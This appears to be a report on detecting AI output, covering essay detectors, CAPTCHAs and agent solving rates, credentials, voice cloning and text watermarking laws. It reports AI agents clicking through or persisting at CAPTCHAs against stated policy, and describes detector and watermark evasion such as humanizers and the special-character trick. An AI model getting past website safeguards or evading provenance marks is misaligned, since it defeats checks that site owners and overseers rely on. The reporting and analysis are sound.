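If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, Gemini's error rate would mean about one false accusation instead of the 90 in the earlier calculation. This weakens but doesn't remove the main argument for watermarks over other detectors. Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents, but its true false-positive rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, ten times the theoretical rate for a green-list watermark. The software also costs less than oral exams would. At standard prices, checking a thousand documents of about 750 words each costs $376 with Pangram and $27 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which did about as well.

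### Edited, imitated and short texts

The accuracy figures for edited text depend partly on what counts as AI writing. Desai and colleagues classed any human text that had passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the changes. In one dataset, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram labels a text AI-assisted only once the editing passes a threshold, so the researchers did not score it on these documents. Under their definition, a detector makes an error if it classes an essay as human after a language model has corrected a few commas, but a school that permits proofreading might consider that result correct.

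A student may also take ideas from a chatbot and write the essay unaided. Desai and colleagues tested models on 50 short stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Opus 5.5 correctly judged the prose of all 50 to be human, but recognised the ideas as AI-made in only 32. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 recognised them in 49. AI-made ideas may be harder to recognise in a set essay, where many students will make the same points, than in the plot of a story.

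Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’* (2026) reports a test of Turnitin's software, which many universities use to check coursework. Lucky Atamhenwan, an academic who also founded an AI company, submitted 81 essays with different amounts of AI text. The software flagged none of the wholly human essays, but it often overstated the AI share when the true figure was between 15% and 40%, and understated it when the figure was 70% or more. If a university punished students according to the score, it would treat some who had used AI a little too harshly and some who had used it heavily too leniently. Turnitin replied that real submissions might give different results from a small set of artificial mixtures.

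The research group Epoch AI tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on ordinary AI passages written from a simple prompt and on others that imitated a particular author's style. All three caught the ordinary passages almost every time but missed far more of the imitations, especially in scientific writing, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. A student could try the same thing by giving a chatbot some old essays to imitate. Other students use "humanizers", programs that reword AI text to get it past detectors. In Jabarian and Imas's test, these worked against GPTZero and Originality.ai but not against Pangram.

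Short texts give any detector less evidence. Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram still did well on passages of under 50 words, while the other two commercial detectors were unsuitable for them. A school that replaced essays with short online answers might therefore make detection harder.

### Bias against non-native writers

In 2023, Liang and colleagues found that seven widely used AI detectors were biased against people writing in a second language. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors judged that AI had written more than half of a set of essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector got wrong had unusually low perplexity, meaning that a language model found their words easy to predict, as it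 tends to when a writer has a limited vocabulary. The detectors flagged fewer TOEFL essays after the researchers used ChatGPT to enrich their vocabulary, and flagged more of the American essays after the researchers used it to simplify them.

Newer evidence suggests that the best detectors have largely overcome this bias. If the 657 essays by English learners in Desai and colleagues' dataset were all among the 9,687 human documents that Pangram classified as human, its true error rate for such writers is probably below about 0.5%. Turnitin responded to the original finding by studying its own detector. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the company reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its recommended minimum of 300 words.

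Schools have less reason to trust free detectors. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts by non-native speakers, using 135,389 documents before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before language models were widely used, false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. A detector that flags every manuscript probably has a badly chosen threshold. The study also included no manuscripts by native speakers, so it can't show that detectors wrongly flag non-native speakers more often.

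The study can show how much style affects detection because the documents in each pair had the same author and content. Editing cut the false positive rate of one detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised Fast-DetectGPT's from 25.2% to 31.6%. Paying for an editor would therefore make a student more or less likely to be falsely flagged, depending on which detector the school used. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents, and none of the 13 detectors tested is a leading commercial product.

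Low average rates for a large group can also hide high rates for a few people, as Garland's calculations showed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* mentions anecdotal evidence that both people and detectors mistake autistic writing styles for AI. A test that groups writers only by first language would miss such a problem.

### From the laboratory to a dispute

Most of these experiments show people or software only a text or a clip. A teacher may also know how a student writes and what the class has covered, although anonymous marking, as at Reading, prevents teachers from using much of that knowledge. *Generative AI tools in reflective essays* describes teaching assistants who noticed essays that seemed to have two authors. One thought that part of an essay was "posh and appeared to be written by a post-graduate student", while the rest sounded like the first-year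 who had submitted it. Comparing an essay with the student's other work probably gives better evidence than looking for general signs of AI, but it can count against a student who has improved or had legitimate help.

Turnitin says a detector's result should start a conversation, and Atamhenwan would treat a score above 60% as one indicator among several. Both approaches work best if the teacher judges the essay independently of the score. *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* warns that a single percentage in a detection report can change how a teacher reads an essay. If a teacher finds an essay suspiciously smooth after seeing a high score, the score may have influenced that impression, so the two may not be separate pieces of evidence.

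A student accused of using AI also needs evidence to respond to. Plagiarism software can point to the source a student copied, whereas most AI detectors give only a verdict and a score. General-purpose models can quote passages and give reasons, but those reasons may not be what decided the verdict, so a student could refute them without addressing its actual basis. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a human must have written a text because a date in it fell before 2022. Yet when Desai and colleagues changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt again.

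In May 2026, people accused a writer of using AI for a story in the literary magazine Granta. The magazine was widely mocked for asking Claude whether AI had written it. The writer was later cleared, and the story won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Desai and colleagues argue that Granta was not naive, "but just a few months early", since models can now recognise AI writing well. But even with a more accurate model, Granta would not have learned how the writer worked, though drafts or notes might have shown this.

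Courts have more ways to investigate than a magazine does. They can hear from the person who made a recording, trace who has held the file since, and compare it with other evidence. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier propose that courts routinely consider such evidence, along with technical screening and expert help, and treat no single tool as decisive. Their proposal goes further than the draft federal rules. Participants in their research judged recordings without any of these aids, so the results don't measure how often courts reach the wrong answer.

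However, courts don't always use the tools they have. Audrey Mitchell, writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, describes a case in which the defence questioned an agent about whether AI had manipulated a video. The judge allowed the questions even though the defence could offer no support for its theory. CivAI's *AI-Generated Evidence is a Threat to Public Trust in the Courts* describes the opposite danger. A woman in Florida spent two days in jail after her former boyfriend allegedly used AI to fabricate text messages from her. She said that nobody had verified them, and prosecutors took eight months to drop the charges. If someone had requested phone records, they might have shown whether she sent the messages.

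## Measurements of CAPTCHAs and their replacements

Websites have been adapting to better programs for more than twenty years, much longer than schools have been adapting to chatbots. Their main tool is the CAPTCHA, a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. Programs now pass many CAPTCHAs about as well as people do, so websites have begun to use other evidence that a visitor is human, such as a token from the visitor's phone.

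### From distorted words to hidden scores

The search engine AltaVista built the first practical test of this kind to stop programs from submitting web pages. It relied on ordinary text-recognition software failing on slightly distorted letters. Yahoo later used a design by von Ahn and colleagues that required anyone opening a free email account to retype a distorted word. These tests depended on people being able to read distorted text better than programs could. By 2014, a program could read the distorted text in the leading test with 99.8% accuracy.

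That leading test was reCAPTCHA, which Google had bought in 2009. Google began replacing its words with photographs in 2012, and version 2, released in 2014, asks visitors to pick out the squares that contain, say, a motorcycle. The test now relied on programs being unable to recognise everyday objects in photographs. That was already doubtful. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) points out that researchers had beaten the main image tests of the time in 2010. Programs solved about 71% of Google's image puzzles in a 2016 study and 85% in a 2020 study.

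Most visitors to a site with version 2 of reCAPTCHA first see only a box to tick beside the words "I'm not a robot". Google judges whether they are human from evidence such as cookies, browsing history and mouse movements, and shows photographs only if this evidence is weak. Version 3, from 2018, sets no puzzle by default. It sends the website a score for each visitor, which the visitor never sees, and the website's owner decides how to use it. Both versions depend on programs being unable to look like a person with an ordinary history of using the web. Researchers' programs passed the tick-box test every time in 2016, and in 2019 other researchers' programs got high scores from version 3 in 97% of attempts.

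Hidden scores depart from the original theory of CAPTCHAs. Von Ahn and colleagues wanted a CAPTCHA's code to be public, with no secret database, so that beating it would require progress on a hard AI problem. A score based on secret rules and browsing records is not built on such a problem, so someone who beats it may have learned only what Google looks for.

Scoring also changes who fails. A person with good eyesight and a new laptop may fail because Google has no record of them. Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer note in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) that websites often give such visitors the image puzzles instead. The puzzles therefore remain in use as a second chance for people with low scores, even though programs can solve them.

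### How people and programs did

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 online workers solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of types found on popular websites. They compared the workers' results with the best published results for programs.

| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Programs: seconds | Programs: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
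| Distorted text | 9–15 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Slider puzzle | 28–30 | not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The comparison is rough because the programs' results come from separate studies, some years older, that used different puzzles. The accuracy figures for people reading distorted text measure how often participants agreed with one another. Agreement rose from 65% to 85% on average when the researchers ignored capitalization, so people probably read the words better than the table suggests.

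If the figures for reCAPTCHA images are right, von Ahn and colleagues' remedy of setting more puzzles would increase programs' advantage over people. Someone who solves 81% of puzzles has a 35% chance of solving five in a row, while a program that solves 85% has a 44% chance. But Searles, Prapty and Tsudik found that people creating real accounts solved 93% of the image puzzles, a higher rate than that program's.

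A year later, Plesner and colleagues removed most of the doubt about images with a program that passed 100% of Google's version 2 image CAPTCHAs. They found no significant difference between the number of challenges the program and people needed to pass. The program's model chose the right category for a picture 82.4% of the time, but Google's test allows people some mistakes too. The researchers tested the program on Google's demonstration page, and a busy commercial site might be stricter.

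Those programs were built for one kind of puzzle, but AI agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, face whatever test a website uses. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA. People passed 93.3% of the time, far more often than even the best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3 model. The most expensive agent cost $94.60 to test and passed 5% of the time.

Newer agents did much better on a different set of puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle, including sliders, jigsaws and icons to click in order. In one condition, the software also checked whether the agent's clicks and drags matched the intended solution method.

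| Condition | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain page, only the answer checked | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% |
| Page with distracting content | 79.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% |
| Harder puzzles (five types) | 62.0% | 24.0% | 37.0% |
| Answer and actions checked (eight types) | 23.8% | 45.0% | 26.3% |

On the eight types in the last row, Opus passed 88.0% of the time when only the answer counted. Checking the actions therefore seems to restore much of the gap between people and programs. But the main results include no pass rate for people, and someone who controls a computer with a switch or by voice might fail the same checks. A website that allows retries also loses much of the benefit. An agent that passes 23.8% of the time would have about a 74% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, if the attempts were independent.

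Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released stronger models since, and reports from September 2026 conflict. Sim (2026), writing for the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that AI completed a 48-level game made of CAPTCHA-like puzzles. Schneier (2026), in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, describes a transcript from an Anthropic security report in which a powerful Claude model couldn't decide which shape differed from the others and went over the images until the test expired. One success and one failure can't establish a pass rate, but both fit Song and colleagues' finding that an agent may do very well on one type of puzzle and badly on another.

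A CAPTCHA can be useful even if programs sometimes pass it. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its purpose as economic, in that the task should be easy for a person but expensive to automate. If each pass cost an attacker one cent, a spammer who earns a tenth of a cent per comment would lose money, but a ticket tout who makes $50 per seat would still profit. Attackers can also buy solutions from CAPTCHA farms, which are businesses that have people solve the puzzles. Better puzzles can't keep these attackers out, because real people are solving them.

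### The time people spend

Searles, Prapty and Tsudik also made the best-known estimate of what CAPTCHAs cost the public. Over about 13 months, they timed 3,625 people solving CAPTCHAs while creating accounts or recovering passwords at the University of California, Irvine. The participants were mostly students and didn't know about the study. The tick box took 1.85 seconds on average and the images took 10.4. About one session in five involved images, so the overall average was 3.53 seconds.

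They then assumed that people had completed 100 million reCAPTCHAs a day since 2009:

- Version 1, with distorted text, ran for five years at 9.8 seconds per test, an average from earlier research. That comes to 497 million hours.
- Version 2 had run for nine years at 3.53 seconds, or 322 million hours.

The total is 819 million hours, which they value at $6.1 billion using a wage of $7.50 an hour, slightly above the US federal minimum. For version 2 alone, the same assumptions give about 36 million hours a year.

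The daily count is the weakest assumption. It comes from a 2010 reCAPTCHA help page, and Google refused to give the researchers its own data. The solving time is probably too low for the general public, since the participants were young and most were close to the university's network. Using the online workers' times from the other study and the same share of images would give between 56 and 92 million hours a year. None of these totals includes people who gave up. In the online study, 30% of those who started a follow-up test quit before the end, but they were leaving a poorly paid task, so a shop can't use that figure to estimate how many customers it loses to CAPTCHAs.

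Searles, Prapty and Tsudik conclude that version 2 has an immense cost and provides no security, and that websites should drop it. The estimate of time supports the claim about cost better than the attack results support the claim about security. The attack results show what a capable attacker can do, but websites also want to stop careless ones, and the study didn't measure how much abuse websites would suffer without the test.

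Their suggestion that reCAPTCHA really exists to earn Google money from tracking and labelled images is weaker still. They value the tracking cookies at $888 billion by counting the full lifetime value of a new cookie in every session, although one person may use the same cookie for hundreds of sessions. Even so, visitors have reason to object to a test that they must take to get an account and whose operator may profit from their answers.

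### Agents that stop at the test

AI companies could spare websites some of this trouble by making their agents stop at a CAPTCHA and give control back to the user. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) announced a browser agent trained to ask the user to take over for logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs. Scrunch (2025), a software company's blog, confirmed that it did. Operator's requests came from cloud computers, so services that protect websites sometimes treated it as a bot and showed a CAPTCHA, which the user then had to solve. Scrunch expected website owners to be pleased but thought the interruptions added "a lot of friction".

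OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent in July 2025. Less than two weeks later, Ars Technica reported that ChatGPT agent had clicked through an "I am not a robot" check. The OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classed the event as a hazard because it had caused no known harm. OpenAI may have relaxed its rule about stopping at tests, or the agent may not have treated a tick box as a CAPTCHA. Either way, such a rule is hard to apply when the test is a hidden score, because the agent cannot see that it is being tested.

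Google leaves more of the decision to the businesses that build agents on its models. When Google released a model for controlling browsers in 2025, The Decoder reported that developers could require the user's confirmation before the agent got past a CAPTCHA, or block it from doing so. Google's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes a safety system that labels each action the model proposes as allowed, in need of confirmation or blocked. The developer's own program then carries out the action, so the developer can ignore the label.

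Anthropic's policy against bypassing other websites' safeguards seems to cover CAPTCHAs, yet in the transcript Schneier describes, the Claude model kept trying to solve one. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) presents the episode as a CAPTCHA stumping a bot. In judging the built-in fix, the attempt matters more than the failure, because a better model might have succeeded.

Even a rule that one company's agents always followed would do little to stop determined attackers. Plesner and colleagues built their program from publicly available software, and CAPTCHA farms don't need AI. The rule applies only to developers who adopt it, and their customers are probably less likely to run spam operations than people who choose other tools.

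The same rule can block people who have good reasons to use an agent. If a blind customer asks an agent to buy a train ticket and the agent stops at a picture puzzle and hands it back, the customer is stuck at the step where they most needed help. Many sites offer an audio alternative, but in an earlier study that Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues cite, people took an average of 28.4 seconds to solve audio CAPTCHAs, compared with 9.8 seconds for text. Speech recognition has also made audio CAPTCHAs insecure. In 2017, a program solved 85% of reCAPTCHA's audio tests.

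A CAPTCHA can't distinguish the blind customer's agent from a ticket tout's, because it tests only whether the visitor is a person. The railway would rather know whether the visitor will buy one ticket or a thousand. Sim describes a shift in internet security from blocking robots to checking what an AI agent has permission to do.

### Device tokens and signed agents

The main replacements require a visitor to present a credential instead of solving a puzzle. They differ in what the credential proves and who can get one.

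| Replacement | What it verifies | Who issues it | Who may be excluded | How someone can lend or sell it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device token (Privacy Pass) | A trusted party has checked the device or account | A token service, often relying on the device's maker | People with old or unsupported devices | Run programs on racks of real phones, or pass on tokens |
| Signed agent (Web Bot Auth) | The request comes from the holder of a particular key | The agent's operator makes its own key | Small developers whom websites don't recognise | Rent out access to the agent, or share the key |
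| Personhood credential | The holder is a person whom the issuer hasn't already enrolled | A government or another trusted body | People without documents, a phone or access to an issuer | Hand over the phone, or approve requests for a buyer |
| World ID | A live person with irises not already enrolled | The World project | People who live far from a scanner or won't have their eyes scanned | Enrol, then give a buyer control of the account |

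Privacy Pass began as a way to spare people repeated CAPTCHAs, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, published it as a standard in 2024. Apple has built a version into iPhones and Macs since 2022. It works in four steps:

1. The website asks the visitor's device for a token.
2. The device proves to Apple that it is genuine and that its account is in good standing.
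3. A separate token service, run by a company such as Cloudflare, signs a disguised random number for the device.
4. The device removes the disguise and sends the signed number to the website, which checks the signature.

The disguise stops the token service from linking the token it signed to the website visit. In the simplest version, the device picks two random numbers, m and r, and sends the service m·rᵉ, where e is part of the service's public key. The service signs this by raising it to its secret power d. The keys are chosen so that (rᵉ)ᵈ = r in the arithmetic they use, so the result is mᵈ·r. The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on m, which the service never received.

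The token takes an honest visitor almost no time, compared with ten seconds for a photo CAPTCHA. But it only confirms that a request comes from a phone, and a person may not be using that phone. An attacker can buy many phones, though limits on how many tokens each device receives make this expensive. The scheme also gives device makers some control over who can use the web easily, and a visitor Apple wrongly rejects may not know whom to ask for a correction.

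Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group took up in 2025, lets an agent identify itself to websites. The agent's operator publishes a public key on its website, and each request the agent sends carries a signature, a time limit and the address of the key. The site the agent visits checks the signature and decides whether to admit that operator's agents. OpenAI signs ChatGPT agent's requests this way, and Cloudflare is among the companies that check the signatures for websites.

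A signature would let the railway admit the blind customer's agent without pretending that it is a person. The signature doesn't show who the customer is or what they authorised, and an honest operator can have dishonest users. But the railway could complain to the operator about those users, which it can't do with anonymous bots. The danger is that websites will admit only agents from a short list of large companies. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can also sign requests, but few websites will have a reason to trust the key.

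### Credentials for people

Some websites need to limit each person to one vote or one account, whether or not the person uses an agent. Steven Adler and colleagues proposed personhood credentials for this purpose in a 2024 paper. An issuer checks that an applicant is a real person who doesn't already have its credential, for example by inspecting a passport in person. The applicant's phone then stores the credential. When a website asks for proof of personhood, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the phone holds a valid credential without revealing which one.

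The phone also derives a pseudonym from the credential and the website's name. A credential always produces the same pseudonym on a given site, so the site can spot a second account. Each site receives a different pseudonym, and the sites can't match the pseudonyms up even if they and the issuer pool their records.

The scheme may last much longer than CAPTCHAs because it relies on AI being unable to appear in person at an issuer's office or break the cryptography, rather than on a puzzle that people solve better than AI. But it doesn't prove that the holder is at the keyboard. A person can lend a credential to an agent that is booking their train, which is helpful, or sell it to a spammer, which is harmful. The limit of one credential per person still helps, because a spammer who wants a thousand accounts has to find a thousand people willing to sell.

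Adler and colleagues want several issuers to compete, so that no single body can decide who counts as a person online. This protects people whom one issuer wrongly rejects, but it also lets someone collect a credential from each. A website that accepts credentials from five issuers may therefore have to tolerate up to five accounts per person.

World ID, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, is the best-known attempt to build something similar on a global scale. An applicant looks into a metal sphere called an Orb, which photographs both irises and turns them into a numerical code. The system compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled and rejects the applicant if it finds a match. The applicant's phone can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that its owner has enrolled, with a different pseudonym for each app.

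By World's count, its Orbs had verified about 12 million people by spring 2025, or roughly one in 700 worldwide. A website that required World ID then would have shut out nearly everyone. Data protection authorities have slowed the project's growth. In 2024, Spain's authority ordered it to stop collecting data, and in 2025 Brazil's barred it from paying people for scans, on the grounds that payment could undermine free consent. Because people can't replace an iris the way they replace a stolen password, mistakes in storing this data could be permanent.

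Payment also makes it easier to find sellers. In 2023, journalists reported that dealers were buying verified World accounts from people in poorer countries. World later added a check that compares the face of the person using the phone with a picture taken at the Orb. The check makes it harder to sell an account outright, but the original owner can still approve requests for a buyer.

### Voices at the bank

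Many banks have used a caller's voice to verify identity. The bank records the customer speaking, reduces the recording to a set of numbers describing the voice, and on later calls accepts anyone whose voice is similar enough. This assumes that an impostor can't produce a close match. In 2023, a journalist for Vice used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank, and in 2024 a BBC reporter did the same with voice checks at Santander and Halifax. These tests show that the voice check can fail, but they don't measure how often thieves succeed, because the reporters were customers who already knew their own account details.

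At a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025, Altman said it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as authorization to move large sums. He added that AI had defeated most common ways of proving identity apart from passwords. He also has a commercial interest, since World sells an alternative, but the journalists' tests support his concern about voiceprints.

Some suppliers have since left the business. Microsoft retired its speaker-recognition service in September 2025, and Amazon set May 2026 as the end of support for Voice ID, its call-centre product. Both companies had announced these plans before Altman spoke, so they aren't evidence that his warning changed anything. A bank that gives up voice checks can send a confirmation request to an app on the customer's registered phone. A thief can't approve the request with a cloned voice, but may still talk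 the customer into approving it. Customers without a smartphone need another way to prove who they are.

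## Refusals, watermarks and provenance labels in public use

For viewers to see a label on an AI-made picture, the generator has to mark the picture, the mark has to survive saving and uploading, and the platform has to read the mark and show a label. Researchers and journalists have tested these steps since 2025, and marks went missing at each one.

### From the generator to the viewer

Many generators added no mark to begin with. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labels in 8%. EU law didn't yet require marks, so these figures reflect voluntary measures. They are percentages of generators, not pictures, and a few large companies' generators probably make most of the pictures.

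A mark can also disappear after the file leaves the generator. In 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video to eight social media platforms. The video came from OpenAI's Sora, which adds a C2PA provenance record to everything it makes, according to the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. Most platforms stripped out the record or ignored it. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was AI-made, and *Platform Transparency Falters* reports that even YouTube made the notice hard to find.

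In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or about 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos from its own tool.

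Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. All the platforms had promised to label such content. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved in five months.

Whether a post got a label depended on the generator, the platform and even the device that uploaded the file. Meta didn't seem to add C2PA records to pictures from its meta.ai site, although it sits on the steering committee of the group that writes the standard. Andy Parsons, who works on the standard at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read these records but sometimes use them internally without showing them to viewers.

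These audits tested an easy case, since all the content came from large companies that had committed to marking it. Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a generator that adds no mark, so platforms probably label a smaller share of deceptive content than of the audits' posts. The audits also used only AI-made posts, so they didn't measure how often platforms wrongly label genuine photographs as AI-made.

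Provenance records are easily stripped out, so OpenAI began adding Google's SynthID watermark to its images as well in May 2026 and to audio in July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Anyone can upload a file to OpenAI's checking tool, which looks for both the record and the watermark. If the tool finds neither, it gives no firm conclusion.

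YouTube now labels videos with significant AI content even when the uploader doesn't disclose it, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Uploaders can dispute a label they think is wrong, unless the video came from one of YouTube's own AI tools or carries a C2PA record identifying it as entirely AI-generated. An uploader whose file carries such a record by mistake therefore could not dispute the label.

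### Why OpenAI held its watermark back

OpenAI first tried to identify AI text without a watermark, releasing a free detector in January 2023. *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) warned people not to base decisions mainly on the detector's results. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing. At those rates, a school that trusted the detector in the earlier example of 10,000 essays, 1,000 of them by AI, would accuse 260 students correctly and 810 wrongly. OpenAI withdrew the detector that July because of its low accuracy.

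The company also had a text watermark, which seemed to work much better. The technology site BGR reported that the watermark was 99.9% accurate on ChatGPT's text. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had been ready for about a year. "It's just a matter of pressing a button," one person told the newspaper, in a passage quoted by the news site OODA Loop.

OpenAI surveyed opinion in April 2023. According to the Journal's account, quoted in a short commentary by the software developer Simon Willison (2024), people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI text by four to one. Among ChatGPT users, however, 69% thought that technology for detecting cheating would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival didn't. BGR made the much stronger claim that about a third would stop using it.

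People don't always do what they tell a survey they will. But even a modest loss of users could make a watermark much less useful to schools, because students who use a chatbot to cheat have the most reason to leave. In the earlier invented example, 80% of cheating students used a marked chatbot and the school caught 63% of ghostwritten essays. If three in ten of the students using the marked chatbot switched to an unmarked rival, the school would catch only 44%, and supervised exams would become the better choice.

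Willison concluded that watermarking was ineffective and a competitive disadvantage, since a determined cheat could use another company's model. That seems right for a company acting alone. If all the leading companies had to add watermarks, none would lose many customers over it, and students would find it harder to avoid watermarks.

OpenAI publicly gave other reasons. According to its *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), the watermark survived paraphrasing well but not translation or rewording by another AI model. A user could also evade it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. OpenAI called such evasion "trivial" for bad actors. It also noted that even a low false positive rate would produce many false positives across a very large amount of text.

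Its other worry was that a watermark could stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. This differs from the bias that Liang and colleagues found, where detectors misclassified people's own writing as AI-generated. The watermark would correctly show that AI had helped, but a teacher or employer might wrongly treat the help as cheating. CEPA, a think tank, gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research and then has AI make the English sound natural. The analysis is still the analyst's own, even if AI produces every word of the final version.

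Watermarking can harm second-language writers, but much of the harm comes from how institutions use the results. A university that permits language help could ask students to explain their work instead of punishing everyone whose essay has a watermark. OpenAI couldn't ensure that universities would do this. It also had a commercial reason to delay watermarking, so it's hard to tell how much concern for these writers influenced the decision.

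### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI do now

All three companies now add watermarks to at least some of their chatbots' text. Google was first. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google uses SynthID in the live Gemini service and has published the text-watermarking code for others to use.

Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a version of the same method. Its *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company added the watermark to comply with the EU's AI Act, but applied it worldwide because it had no lasting way to limit it by region. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the watermark also covered older Claude models by December, though some of them may not mark text reliably when a developer changes certain settings.

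The response shows what a company risks by marking more than its rivals do. The technology blog Daring Fireball called the watermark "a perversion of writing". Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) noted that a press office's own release could carry an AI mark even if the office used Claude only to tidy or translate it. Small businesses and Reddit users also objected, according to CREATe, a copyright research centre, and a developer released a tool meant to remove the watermark. These reactions don't show how many customers left.

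The Gemini trial found no significant difference in users' ratings of text with and without a watermark, which contradicts critics' argument that a watermark must make writing worse because it affects word choice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking, said quality suffers only in texts shorter than about 200 tokens. The concern about edited text is better founded. Anthropic says that text Claude has lightly proofread may contain too few of its words for the watermark to be detected, but a translation by Claude carries the full watermark, even if a person wrote the whole original.

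OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, in October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that it covers ChatGPT and Codex, the company's coding tool, but only for users in the EU. Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can turn it on anywhere, but it is off by default. OpenAI said the regional launch gave it "room to learn". Limiting the launch to the EU also spares the company most of the disadvantage its survey had suggested, because the EU requires its rivals to mark their text too. British and American universities gain almost nothing from the watermark because of this regional limit.

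OpenAI's test results are weaker than the figure the press reported in 2024. When set to flag about 1% of unwatermarked text, the company's detector caught about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, and changing a quarter of the words cut detection to 17%.

A false positive rate of 1% removes the main advantage a watermark is supposed to have. It would mean 90 false accusations among 9,000 honest students. In Desai and colleagues' test, the detection software Pangram flagged none of 9,687 human documents and caught 97% of AI ones without a watermark, though the comparison is rough because the texts differed. If the evidence grows with length, as it does for the green list, OpenAI could also use a far stricter threshold on 2,000-token essays and still catch nearly every unedited watermarked one.

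But a teacher can't run that check. OpenAI gives its text detector only to approved researchers and expert organisations, because it fears the public would misinterpret missed watermarks and false positives. Anthropic's detector is in a private preview that educational organisations, including universities, can apply to join. Limiting access protects students from careless accusations, but most schools still can't use the watermarks these companies now add.

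### Laws that require marks

The EU, California and China now require AI companies to mark what their systems produce. The laws differ in which content they cover and what they require of platforms.

| | EU AI Act, Article 50 | California AI Transparency Act | China's labelling measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks from older systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
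| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Every provider, with some exemptions | Providers with more than a million monthly users | Every covered service, in the file's metadata |
| Visible label | Professional users, on deepfakes and some public-interest text | Providers must offer users the option | Services such as chatbots and voice cloning |
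| Platforms | No separate duty in Article 50 | Large platforms must keep and show provenance data from January 2027 | Must check uploads for marks and label them |

EU law sets different duties for companies that provide AI systems and those that use them, called deployers. Providers have to make output detectable by software, while deployers have to tell people about deepfakes and about AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page, providers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December that year to comply with the marking duty. Morgan Lewis (2026), a law firm, notes that deployers got no extra time and that their duties began in August.

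The exemptions are wide. A provider doesn't have to mark the results of standard editing, such as grammar suggestions, or output that doesn't substantially change what the user put in, according to *Article 50, checked* by scrutineyes. The duty to disclose AI use in public-interest text doesn't apply if a person has genuinely reviewed the text and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The Act also doesn't treat people as deployers when they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay therefore probably has no duty under the Act to say so, and the Act doesn't require the school to look for a watermark.

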